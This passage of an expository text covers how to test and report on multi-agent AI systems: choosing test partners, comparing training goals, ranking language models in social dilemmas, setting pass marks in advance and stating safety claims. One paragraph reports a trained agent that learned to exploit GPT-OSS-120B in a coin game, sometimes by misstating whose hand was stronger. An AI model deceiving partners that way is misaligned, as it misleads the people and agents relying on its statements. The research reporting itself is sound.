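When each test uses a lot of resources, a developer with dozens of possible partners may want to keep only a few. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called RPOSST for choosing them. It starts from a table of results for some existing agents with every available partner. It then looks for a small set of partners, and a weight for each, that give a weighted average score close to the average over the full set.

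The small test has to remain accurate for agents that don't exist yet, and for whatever weights the developer may later want to give the partners. RPOSST deals with both uncertainties through a measure called k-of-N robustness. Each round of its optimisation is a game:

1. The designer proposes weights for each possible small set of partners.
2. The game draws N random pairs, each consisting of an existing agent and a set of weights for the full test.
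3. An opponent picks the k pairs for which the small test is least accurate.
4. The designer pays the average error over those k pairs and adjusts the weights.

The ratio k/N sets the degree of caution. When k equals N, the designer minimises the average error. When k = 1 and N is large, the designer minimises something close to the largest error. If k/N stays fixed while N grows, the measure approaches CVaR at level k/N. The same measure applies to partner scores. For Agent B, the 1-of-10 measure is the expected lowest score among ten random partners, calculated earlier as 31. The 10-of-100 measure is about 24.3, and as N grows with k/N fixed at 1/10, the measure approaches B's CVaR of 24. When the list of pairs is finite, RPOSST can use CVaR directly, without random draws.

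Morrill and colleagues tested the CVaR version at the 1% level on a simple passing game, on results from two computer poker competitions with 12 and 15 programs, and on one-on-one races in Gran Turismo 7. In the main experiments, they hid a fifth of the agents, used the rest to choose two test opponents, and measured how far the hidden agents' scores based on those two opponents were from their full scores. They repeated this with 100 random choices of hidden agents.

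RPOSST roughly matched or beat the best simpler method in every setting. Its clearest advantage was in the 2017 poker data, where, unlike most of the other methods, it could give the two opponents very unequal weights. When the racing score included a penalty for collisions, all the methods had larger errors and RPOSST had no clear lead.

In the races without that penalty, RPOSST reduced 46 opponents to two and chose the same pair in 90% of the trials. One is a strong driver that wins about half its races. The other is a weaker driver that the best agents beat almost every time, but it separates the worst agents from the rest. Racing against these two identified the same three leading agents as racing against all 46.

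RPOSST takes the table as given, but its entries are noisy. Morrill and colleagues report in their supplementary material that each racing result is an average over 20 races, so the win rate for an evenly matched pair has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The poker competitions reduced noise by playing each deal twice with the seats swapped, so that luck with the cards largely cancelled out. Evaluators of other agents can similarly give every agent the same starting situations.

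RPOSST protects the accuracy of an average score. Its worst cases are the agents and weights for which the small test would be misleading, not the partners with whom an agent does badly. Its guarantee extends to future agents only if they behave like mixtures of the existing ones. Testing against two well-chosen opponents can be enough to pick the fastest driver, but it can't show that the driver is safe with the other 44 opponents.

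## Evidence from agents trained and ranked on different summaries

Developers can also use a summary as a training goal. An agent trained to raise its average score can behave very differently from one trained to raise its minimum. Comparing such agents shows which behavior each summary rewards and what side effects training on it has.

### Three training goals in a prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues trained separate agents for the highest average score, the highest minimum score and the smallest worst-case regret. To train for the average, they used every partner equally often. For the other two goals, they kept shifting the mix of partners towards those with whom the agent currently scored lowest or had the most regret, while the agent learned to do better under the current mix.

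Their first test is a three-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, where each player earns 4 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The training partners are nine simple strategies, such as always defecting, tit-for-tat and random play, plus a copy of the agent. The test partners are the 512 random variants of those nine strategies, again plus a copy of the agent. The game is small enough to calculate training updates exactly, so sampling noise doesn't affect what the agents learn.

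| Agent trained for | Average, training partners | Minimum | Largest regret | Average, new variants | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Minimum | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Largest regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| No training (random play) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

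With the training partners, each agent does best on the measure it was trained for. The regret-trained agent is a reasonable compromise, giving up 0.31 points of average score for a noticeably smaller worst-case regret. The agent trained for the minimum gives up much more to gain one more point of minimum score. It mostly defects, and its largest regret is well above that of random play.

This agent never learned how to treat a cooperative partner because it trained almost entirely with the partner who always defects. Villin and colleagues suggest that a different agent could keep the same minimum and have a smaller worst-case regret.

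That is impossible in this game if an agent's possible partners include a copy of itself. An agent scores at most 1 point a round against a partner who always defects, so its minimum score can't exceed 3. To reach 3, it must defect in the first round and keep defecting for as long as its partner does. Two copies of such an agent therefore always defect and score 3 each, while two cooperators would score 12 each. Any agent with a minimum of 3 thus has a maximum regret of at least 9.

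With the new variants, the agent trained for the minimum also has the best average. Villin and colleagues take this as a sign that training for the average doesn't give the best robustness to new partners. A change in how much each partner counts toward the average probably explains most of the result. The agent's copy is one of ten training partners but only one of 513 test partners, and the agent does worse with it than with any other partner. Leaving the copy out would raise the agent's training average from 7.69 to about 8.2. The agent trained for the average loses from the same change, because its strategy is close to cooperating until the partner defects, which works well between copies.

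An agent trained only with copies of itself did worse than random play on all three measures, with both sets of partners.

### The cooking game

The second test used two kitchens from Melting Pot's version of Overcooked, where each delivered soup earns both cooks 20 points. Villin and colleagues trained ten bots as training partners and another ten, in the same way, as test partners. Differences in how much each bot cared about the other cook's reward, and about avoiding penalties, made their habits vary. The agents also played Melting Pot's own scenarios. These are average results over the two kitchens and three training runs:

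| Agent trained for | Average, training bots | Minimum | Largest regret | Average, Melting Pot | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 210 | 97 | 358 | 172 | 106 | 228 |
| Minimum | 267 | 225 | 266 | 274 | 225 | 118 |
| Largest regret | 232 | 144 | 231 | 207 | 149 | 187 |

Here the agent trained for the minimum wins on most measures. In the Melting Pot scenarios, it even has much lower worst-case regret than the agent trained to reduce regret. The regret-trained agent has lower worst-case regret with both sets of bots, but with the test bots the difference (248 against 266) is well within the uncertainty from three runs.

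The agent trained to maximize its average score with the training bots averaged 210 with them, while an agent trained for a different objective averaged 267. The first agent's training missed a better average that was attainable, so the differences in the table reflect how well the three training procedures worked as well as which objectives they used.

Villin and colleagues offer two explanations. The regret-trained agent relied on estimated best responses, each learned from only 10 million steps of practice, and poor estimates would direct its training towards the wrong partners. The changing partner mix may also have acted as a curriculum, giving the agent more practice where it was weakest. When all partners were weighted equally in one kitchen, the agent's lowest score stayed close to zero throughout training.

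Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. To test the curriculum explanation, one could give the average-trained agent the same changing mix early in training, then return to equal weights. Three runs in two kitchens, with the same twenty bots each time, are also too few to show that training for the minimum works better in general.

In ROTATE's experiments, by contrast, training against score-lowering partners worked worst in the tasks that most require cooperation. One likely reason is that ROTATE's comparison method could create new partners, including saboteurs. Villin and colleagues' procedure could, at worst, pair the agent with the most difficult of ten bots that had all learned to cook.

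### Three rankings of the same language models

Tewolde and colleagues ranked their six language models in three ways from the same matches. The models played four social dilemmas, each under several sets of rules meant to make cooperation worthwhile, and were told to maximise their own points. All three rankings use expected payoffs, but each uses a different mix of partners. The mean payoff uses the even mix described earlier. The payoff after evolution uses the evolved mix, which is calculated by assuming that users switch to whatever has been working. Deviation ratings use an equilibrium mix.

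The deviation ratings are based on a hypothetical coordinator who draws a combination of models from a known distribution and recommends one to each user. The distribution is an equilibrium if no user could gain on average by ignoring the recommendation and always using one particular model. The method finds the equilibrium that makes ignoring the recommendation as unattractive as possible, then ranks a model higher the less a user would lose by always choosing it.

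Adding an exact copy of a model leaves the other models' deviation ratings unchanged, but it can change their equal-weight means. This matters here because two of the six entries, a third of the assumed population, are versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

The next table gives the results when players could agree on payments to each other. A payoff of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

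| Model | Mean payoff | Payoff after evolution | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Claude ranks below Qwen by mean payoff but above it by the other two measures. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under these rules, which loses it points while models that occasionally defect are still common. Its payoff rises as those models become less common. But the margins of error on both models' mean payoffs are almost 0.3, so the reversal is only suggestive. GPT-4o ranks last on all three measures.

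Changing the rules of the game had a larger effect on the ranking than changing the summary. Gemini without reasoning had the highest mean payoff when players could agree on payments, but the lowest, 0.09, when players changed partners every round and saw a detailed history of each new partner. Qwen came first under those rules, with 0.32. Testing under the wrong rules can therefore distort a ranking more than choosing the wrong summary.

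Many of the difficult partners also disappear from the evolved mix. When players meet repeatedly, the population's average payoff rises from 0.59 to 0.99 as models that do badly die out. The 0.99 may be a fair forecast for a market in which everyone wants a good payoff and can change models, but it is a poor basis for claims about safety against people who attack agents for fun, because low payoffs don't drive them out.

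### When caution increases cooperation

Training for the minimum taught an agent to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, but a milder form of caution can make agents more cooperative. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study agents that share a reward but pay for their own effort. Each agent prepares for a partner who behaves somewhat worse than expected. Its cautious score is:

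the minimum over partner behaviours p of [ average score against p + (1/τ) × divergence of p from the partner's actual behaviour ]

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, as in one of the distributionally robust scores described earlier. The formula penalizes distance instead of limiting it to a fixed radius, and it changes how a partner acts rather than how common each type of partner is. A larger τ reduces the penalty for large departures and makes the agent more cautious.

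Qu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two robots that push an object towards a target. Both are rewarded for getting it there and penalized for effort. Without caution, each supplies a third of the push needed, so the object stops two thirds of the way there. With more caution, each robot relies less on the other and pushes harder. Both do best when each supplies 40%. If caution leads each to supply 50%, the object reaches its target, but the extra effort leaves both worse off than without caution.

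They prove that in these games the shared reward always rises with caution, as long as τ is in the range where an equilibrium exists. They also prove that in two-player games with a symmetric shared reward, enough caution rules out any equilibrium in which one player's effort costs exceed the other's by more than a chosen amount. An agent that leaves all the work to its partner loses a great deal if the partner stops, so a cautious agent does some of the work itself.

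This was tested in a small kitchen where delivering an onion earns the team 10 points and each move deducts 0.2 points from the agent that makes it. Thirty pairs of agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 30 with the cautious method, and agents from different pairs then worked together. In every ordinary pair, one agent had learned to stand by while the other worked, and two idle agents from different pairs achieved almost nothing together. In the cautious pairs both agents worked, and these pairs earned more than the ordinary ones even when agents kept their original partners.

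In a game of tag where two chasers cooperate to catch a runner, cautious chasers did slightly worse than ordinary ones in training. With new partners and a new runner, the cautious chasers kept almost all of their performance, while the ordinary chasers' results fell sharply.

The method also helped small language models that solved school mathematics problems by exchanging answers over three rounds. Qu and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if both models ended with the right answer. Accuracy rose in all six pairings of different models. The smallest improvement was from 60.5% to 62.2%, and the largest was from 71.1% to 84.8%. With an untrained partner, the trained model's own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points.

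These comparisons are only against ordinary training in which each agent learns independently, so they don't show whether the method beats approaches such as ROTATE that train with a varied set of partners. They also report averages and spread across pairings, which give little information about performance with the worst partner.

### When caution destroys cooperation

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, reach the opposite conclusion about caution in a stag hunt. In one of their examples, hunting stag pays 5 if the partner joins in and −5 if not, while hunting hare always pays 2. Stag is the better choice only if the partner joins in more than 70% of the time. The title refers to the welfare agents lose by playing safe. In this example, their joint payoff is 4 if both hunt hare, compared with 10 if both hunt stag.

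A cautious agent that subtracts a penalty for variable returns needs a more reliable partner to choose stag, because only stag has a variable return. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the required chance that the partner also chooses stag rises from 70% to about 87%. The paper's formula gives only about 72% because it divides the increase by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, so it understates the warning.

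Ganguly and colleagues propose applying caution to learning instead. When its partner has been unpredictable, their agent takes smaller learning steps after choosing stag, so that a few accidental defections don't end cooperation. Against a partner whose strategy kept changing at random, this agent settled on stag, while one with ordinary training chose it about 63% of the time.

In another experiment, partners behaved randomly 40% of the time. Risk-averse agents ended up choosing stag about half the time, compared with more than 90% for risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents. This result fits the warning about penalising variable returns but conflicts with the paper's claim that risk-neutral learning loses cooperation when partners are noisy.

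There are other reasons to give these experiments little weight. The paper calls the same setting risk-seeking in one experiment and risk-averse in the other. Two of its three predicted thresholds don't follow from its formula, including one given as 0.58 that should be 0.68. The argument about the 70% threshold doesn't depend on the experiments and is easy to check by hand.

The two papers are compatible because their games reward cooperation differently. One of Qu and colleagues' examples is a shared chore. Both players get 1 if at least one of them does it, and doing it costs 0.4. An agent that does the chore gets 0.6 for certain, so it should leave the chore to its partner only if the partner is more than 60% likely to do it. Suppose a cautious agent allows for the partner's chance of cooperating being 20 percentage points lower than estimated:

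| Game | Estimated chance that the partner cooperates | Choice at the estimate | Choice with a 20-point allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chore | 70% | Leave it to the partner (0.7 against 0.6) | Do the chore (0.6 against 0.5) |
| Stag hunt | 80% | Hunt stag (3 against 2) | Hunt hare (2 against 1) |

Caution increases cooperation when the agent's effort can replace the partner's, and reduces it when cooperating benefits the agent only if the partner also cooperates. The opening move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is like the stag hunt, because cooperating benefits the agent only if the partner reciprocates. Many kitchens are more like the chore, because a cook can often still deliver soup alone if the partner stops working. This may partly explain why training for the minimum did well in Villin and colleagues' kitchens and badly in their prisoner's dilemma.

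Before training, a developer can make a rough check by asking what the agent should do if its partner suddenly contributes less. If the agent should contribute less too, training it for a robust score or a minimum is likely to make it less cooperative.

### Grading agents trained to reciprocate

An agent can cooperate only with partners who cooperate in return, instead of being cautious with everyone. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to do this using a method called Advantage Alignment. The resulting behavior resembles tit-for-tat, because training reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done well and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has recently done badly.

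In one game used by Piche and colleagues, two players exchange messages and then divide coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player has a private clue about who values the coins more. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and let that player take the coins. Piche and colleagues compared their reciprocal agents with selfish agents, trained on their own reward, and cooperative agents, trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The first three score columns below are their results. The last three apply the summaries to those results, with equal weights and with regret measured against the best of the three agents.

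| Agent | With cooperative partners | With selfish partners | With reciprocal partners | Mean | Minimum | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Selfish | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 11.6 |
| Reciprocal | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 37.6 | 26.2 | 5.7 |

The reciprocal agent has the best mean and the smallest worst-case regret, while the selfish agent has the best minimum by 1.3 points. An evaluator who used only the minimum would choose the selfish agent, despite its much lower score with reciprocal partners. If the test included no reciprocal partners, the selfish agent would come first on all three summaries.

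As in Villin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the result depends on whether copies of the agent count as partners. A developer that expects its agents to meet each other often should include copies, weighted by how often they will meet. If they will rarely meet, counting a copy as one of a few equally weighted partners gives it far too much influence on the result.

Testing against a fixed list of partners can also miss strategies that a partner could learn. Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in the coin game. The agent learned to exploit the model, sometimes by misstating whose hand was stronger. A new agent trained the same way against the reciprocal agents learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most. This is useful evidence that the reciprocal agents are robust, but it doesn't guarantee how they would fare against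 the worst possible partner.

Training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, so the scores in the table average over agents that behave very differently. To support a safety claim, a developer needs results for the specific trained agent it plans to release.

### Using these results in an evaluation

An agent's training goal is weak evidence about its scores. In the cooking game, an agent trained for the average did not have the best average, and one trained to reduce regret did not have the smallest regret in the Melting Pot scenarios. An evaluator should calculate every summary from test results, whatever the developer says the agent was trained to do.

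Test partners should also be different from training partners. In the cooking game, the agent trained for the minimum averaged at least 225 with every one of its training bots. With a second set of bots, which Villin and colleagues made in the same way, its minimum was 66. If a developer trains an agent to pass a stated limit with known partners, passing with them is little evidence that it will pass with new ones. Training can also worsen whatever the limit leaves out, as with the quantile limits described earlier.

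None of these studies shows which summary best predicts how an agent will do in deployment. To find out, researchers could rank a varied group of finished agents by each summary on one set of partners, then check which ranking best predicts serious failures with partners they meet later. Villin and colleagues' experiments come closest, but they involve only a handful of agents and very simple tasks. Until someone runs a larger test of this kind, the safety claim is a better guide to choosing a summary than the success of agents trained on that summary.

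## Setting the pass mark and reporting the result

Suppose an evaluator requires a CVaR of at least 12 but has not fixed the level α. Agent A's CVaR is 7 at the 10% level and 21 at the 20% level, and it reaches 12 at about 16%. A developer who sees the results first can therefore make A pass by choosing α. To prevent this, the evaluator should write down the whole decision rule before testing, then publish enough data afterwards for others to apply their own rules.

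### Before the test

The plan should settle these points in order, because each depends on the ones before it:

1. The claim, in one of the six forms described earlier, and the deployment it covers.
2. The score, including whose results it measures, on what scale, and whether it describes single episodes or averages per partner.
3. The partner types, their shares of encounters, the evidence for those shares, and a rule for deciding when two partners count as one type.
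4. The summary, its level α or radius ε, and the pass mark, with a reason for each.
5. The number of partners and episodes, the confidence level, the method for calculating bounds, and a rule for excluding failed runs.

An operator can set the confidence level by comparing how bad the two possible errors would be, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If deploying an unsafe agent would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the operator should deploy only when the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the agent is safe. If the odds were even before the test, a pass must be at least 100 times as likely for a safe agent as for an unsafe one. At 95% confidence, up to one unsafe agent in twenty passes, so a pass might multiply the odds by only 20, and this operator needs at least 99% confidence.

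A dated public record of the plan shows that it was made before the results were known. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a strict version of this practice. In March 2026 the researchers registered their datasets, 11 test configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds for models that did not yet exist, and later applied them to six new releases. An evaluator could do the same for the next version of an agent.

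Some trial and error before writing the plan is normal, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls for researchers to disclose it, including how many prompts they tried. In a partner test, that means listing the partners that the evaluator tried and dropped, since these may be the ones the agent failed with. If the procedure changes later, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results.

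### After the test

The report should start with the full table, giving each partner's score, share of encounters and number of episodes, plus the best attainable scores if the claim is about regret. Readers must be able to tell whether a figure counts partners or episodes. As an example of a similar ambiguity, Kaur points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a response more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figures show how many prompts could produce harm but not what share of responses was harmful.

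Attackers may also learn from a full table which approach works. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse. The evaluator can share the partners' exact instructions only with an auditor and still publish every row, rather than merging rows, which could raise CVaR.

After the table come two curves. One shows CVaR at every α and rises from the minimum to the mean. The other shows the distributionally robust score at every ε and falls from the mean to the minimum. For total variation, some points on the second curve are:

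| Radius ε | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| 0.05 | 68.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 |
| 0.10 | 64.6 | 54.0 | 61.4 |
| 0.20 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 53.2 |
| 0.30 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| 0.50 | 30.2 | 31.2 | 28.6 |

A curve makes cherry-picking harder because the developer no longer chooses which level the reader sees. Agent A's developer can still emphasise the 21 at 20%, but readers can also see the 7 at 10%. A developer could still choose easy partners, merge types or pick a flattering score, so the plan has to specify the partners, types and score too.

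Both curves need confidence bounds that hold at all levels simultaneously. For CVaR, the limits on the whole distribution described earlier provide these bounds. For the robust score, the evaluator has to replace the minimum with the lowest possible score, because a random sample can't bound the minimum.

Joint bounds are wider than separate ones, sometimes much wider. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, compared the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, giving each code repository equal weight. With a required lead of 2 points, 5 of the 45 pairs had a stable winner when each pair had its own 95% interval, but none did when the intervals had to hold for all pairs together.

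### When one agent is better at every level

If one agent's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every α, and higher at some α, the first agent has second-order stochastic dominance over the second, and there is no need to argue about which α to use. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) explains that everyone who wants higher scores and dislikes risk would choose the dominant agent. Someone dislikes risk in this sense if they value each extra point no more than the one before. First-order dominance is stricter because it requires every quantile to be at least as high. When it holds, even people who enjoy risk would choose the dominant agent, as long as they want higher scores.

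None of A, B and C dominates another. The CVaR curves of A and B cross at an α of about 42%, those of B and C cross at about 33%, and those of A and C cross twice, at 6% and 55%.

The repaired version of A described earlier scores 40 with exploiters and 10 with saboteurs. It would have first-order dominance over B but only second-order dominance over C, because C scores 64 with erratic partners and the repaired agent scores 60.

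Dominance under one partner mix may not hold under another. The repaired agent would stay ahead of B under any mix, because it does at least as well as B with every type of partner. But it could fall behind C on the mean if erratic partners made up more than two thirds of encounters.

When no agent dominates all the others, the evaluator can report the set of agents that no other agent dominates. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) do this for text-generation methods in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, using one automatic measure and two human ratings. They argue that a full ranking would require weights that are hard to justify. In the running example, the set contains all three agents, so the operator still has to choose among them.

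### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 language models on how well they followed instructions in 5,000 test items, after combining eight automatic measures into one score per answer. Strict dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample because it must hold at every level, so they measured how close each model came to it. At each level α, they multiplied each model's CVaR by α and squared the difference between two models' results. A model's violation ratio is the share of the total squared difference that comes from levels where its result is lower. The model with the lowest average ratio against the others ranks first.

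Flan-T5 ranked close to last by this method but sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others but not how badly it loses. Nitsure and colleagues also ranked five models by how toxic their completions were on about 20,000 prompts. MPT 30B came first and Llama 2 70B last under both first-order and second-order dominance.

This relaxed version loses the main advantage of strict dominance. In the running example, the average violation ratios are 0.22 for A, 0.31 for C and 0.97 for B, so A ranks first even though it averages 7 over its worst tenth of encounters. Multiplying CVaR by α shrinks the differences at low levels, where B leads, so the large differences near the mean determine the ranking. A high rank by this method is therefore weak evidence that an agent's worst results are acceptable.

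### Choosing between the three agents

Suppose the operator requires a mean of at least 60 and a CVaR at 10% of at least 12, and will take the passing agent with the highest mean. Treating the scores as exact gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (at least 60) | 73.2 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| CVaR at 10% (at least 12) | 7 | 24 | 15 |
| Result | Rejected | Passes | Passes and wins |

C is the choice for any CVaR pass mark above 7 and up to 15. With a lower mark the choice would be A, and with a higher one, up to 24, it would be B. But C has little room for error. If saboteurs rose from 5% to 6% of encounters, its CVaR would fall to 12, even though the break-even shift for its mean is about 0.12.

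In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) recommend the same kind of rule for choosing language models. They measure how much a model's accuracy varies when harmless details of its instructions change, require an acceptable grade for stability, and then pick the most accurate model that qualifies. However, their grades divide the tested models into quarters, so a model can move up a grade because someone adds a less stable competitor, which a fixed pass mark would prevent.

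The alternative is to fold both numbers into one sum:

w × mean + (1 − w) × CVaR at 10%

Agent B wins if w is below 0.48, C wins if w is between 0.48 and 0.69, and A wins if w is above 0.69. At w = 0.75, the totals are 56.7 for A, 51.0 for B and 56.0 for C.

A weighted sum avoids arbitrary cut-offs. Under the joint pass marks, an agent with a mean of 90 and a CVaR of 11.9 would lose to one with a mean of 60 and a CVaR of 12. Once an agent has passed, a better tail also does not improve its rank, so C would beat an agent with a mean of 69.5 and a CVaR of 60.

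A weighted sum lets average gains offset harm in the tail, and pass marks prevent this. At w = 0.75, one extra point of mean makes up for three lost points of CVaR, even if the people who gain are not the people who lose. Readers also can't infer either the mean or the CVaR from a total of 56.7. For a safety claim, pass marks are therefore better for results that the operator would refuse however high the mean. Among the agents that pass, a weighted sum is a reasonable way to choose.

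Either way, the two numbers should appear separately. Huang recommends this for success and cost, and calculates the weight on cost at which the preferred agent changes. In a customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost first place to o4-mini once a dollar of running costs counted for more than about 5 percentage points of success. Publishing such switching points, like the 0.48 and 0.69 above, lets readers apply their own weights.

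Weights can also come from data. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose scoring agents by the mean minus penalties for unstable rankings and widely spread results. They plan to fit the weights so that the score predicts rankings on new tasks. Good predictions would not settle how much harm a higher mean can justify. Like the earlier variance penalty, the penalty for spread can rank a dominated agent first.

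### Duplicated partners

Near-identical partners can change the result if the evaluator weights every partner equally. The next table starts with one partner of each type and then adds copies:

| Test partners | Mean: A | B | C | CVaR at 20%: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each type | 50.8 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| One extra unconditional cooperator | 57.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 5.0 |
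| Two extra exploiters | 39.1 | 45.4 | 45.1 | 5.7 | 18.0 | 8.6 |

Each agent has the best mean in one of the three tests. CVaR rises in both of the larger tests, even the one with more exploiters, because the single saboteur makes up less than a fifth of the partners. For the same reason, C's 20% quantile rises from 0 to 30. The minimum and the largest regret are the same in all three tests. When scores are noisy, though, adding near-copies of partners tends to lower even the measured minimum.

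*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem for agents tested against each other. In its example, three agents beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so none is best. Adding a copy of one agent makes the agent that beats it look superior. The paper proposes Nash averaging, which finds a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average and scores each agent against it. If several such mixes exist, the method uses the most even one. An agent and its copies split the weight that the agent would have had alone.

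"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied a version of this method to 20 players on 54 Atari games, and the human player tied with the best agents. The paper concluded that the usual set of games favours tasks that agents do well on.

Nash averaging doesn't let the evaluator choose the weights, as Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a method can't give important tasks more weight if it ignores copies. The objection is stronger for partner mixes, where repetition may be evidence of how common a type is. Ten exploiters in a random sample of 100 encounters suggest that exploiters are common, but ten written by a designer don't. For a claim about deployment, it is better to group designed near-duplicates and divide the type's estimated share among them.

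### The wrong party's payoff

A careful report can still measure the wrong thing. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scores language models in five games by their own gains. In four of the games, Mistral-Nemo 12B gained the most of six individual models. This result is useful to someone who wants a model that wins points, but it would be poor evidence that the model is harmless. For example, one game is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms decide how much to produce. They can raise their profits by producing less, at the expense of customers who are not in the game.

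Choosing a different summary of the agent's own scores doesn't show whether it harms others. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where half the partners always cooperate and half always defect. An agent that always defects gets 5 points a round with cooperators and 1 with defectors, while an agent that always cooperates gets 4 and 0. The defecting agent scores higher on the mean, the minimum, and every quantile and CVaR, but it leaves its cooperative partners with 0 points a round instead of 4. To support a claim about harm to others, the evaluator has to calculate the summaries from the results of the people who might be harmed.

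### A model statement

Kaur's reporting template includes a line for the strongest claim that a test supports. For example, if none of 520 prompts produces harm, the strongest claim is that the harm rate is below 1 in 174, with 95% confidence and assuming the prompts are independent.

For Agent C, suppose the operator runs a fresh test with 2,000 randomly drawn partners, still treating each partner's score as exact. C scores 0 with 100 saboteurs and at least 30 with everyone else. With 95% confidence, partners who hold it below 30 make up at most 5.9% of the mix. At worst, 5.9 percentage points of the lowest 10 are at 0 and the other 4.1 are at 30, so CVaR is at least 12.3. With 1,000 partners and 50 saboteurs, the bound would have been about 11, and C would have failed. The statement could read:

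- **Claim:** For the next three months, Agent C's mean score with signed-in customers will be at least 60, and no group making up 10% or more of its encounters will average below 12.
- **Evidence:** In a test with 2,000 randomly drawn partners, the lower bounds were 66.8 for the mean and 12.3 for CVaR at 10%, each with 95% confidence. The evaluator fixed the partner types, level and pass marks beforehand. The full table and both curves are attached.
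- **Assumptions:** Encounters will come from the same mix as the test partners, and no score can fall below 0. The operator will check the logs every month and withdraw the claim if partners who hold C below 30 exceed 6% of encounters.
- **Outside the claim:** Single episodes, partners who are not signed-in customers, and harm to anyone else, because the score measures only Agent C's own results.
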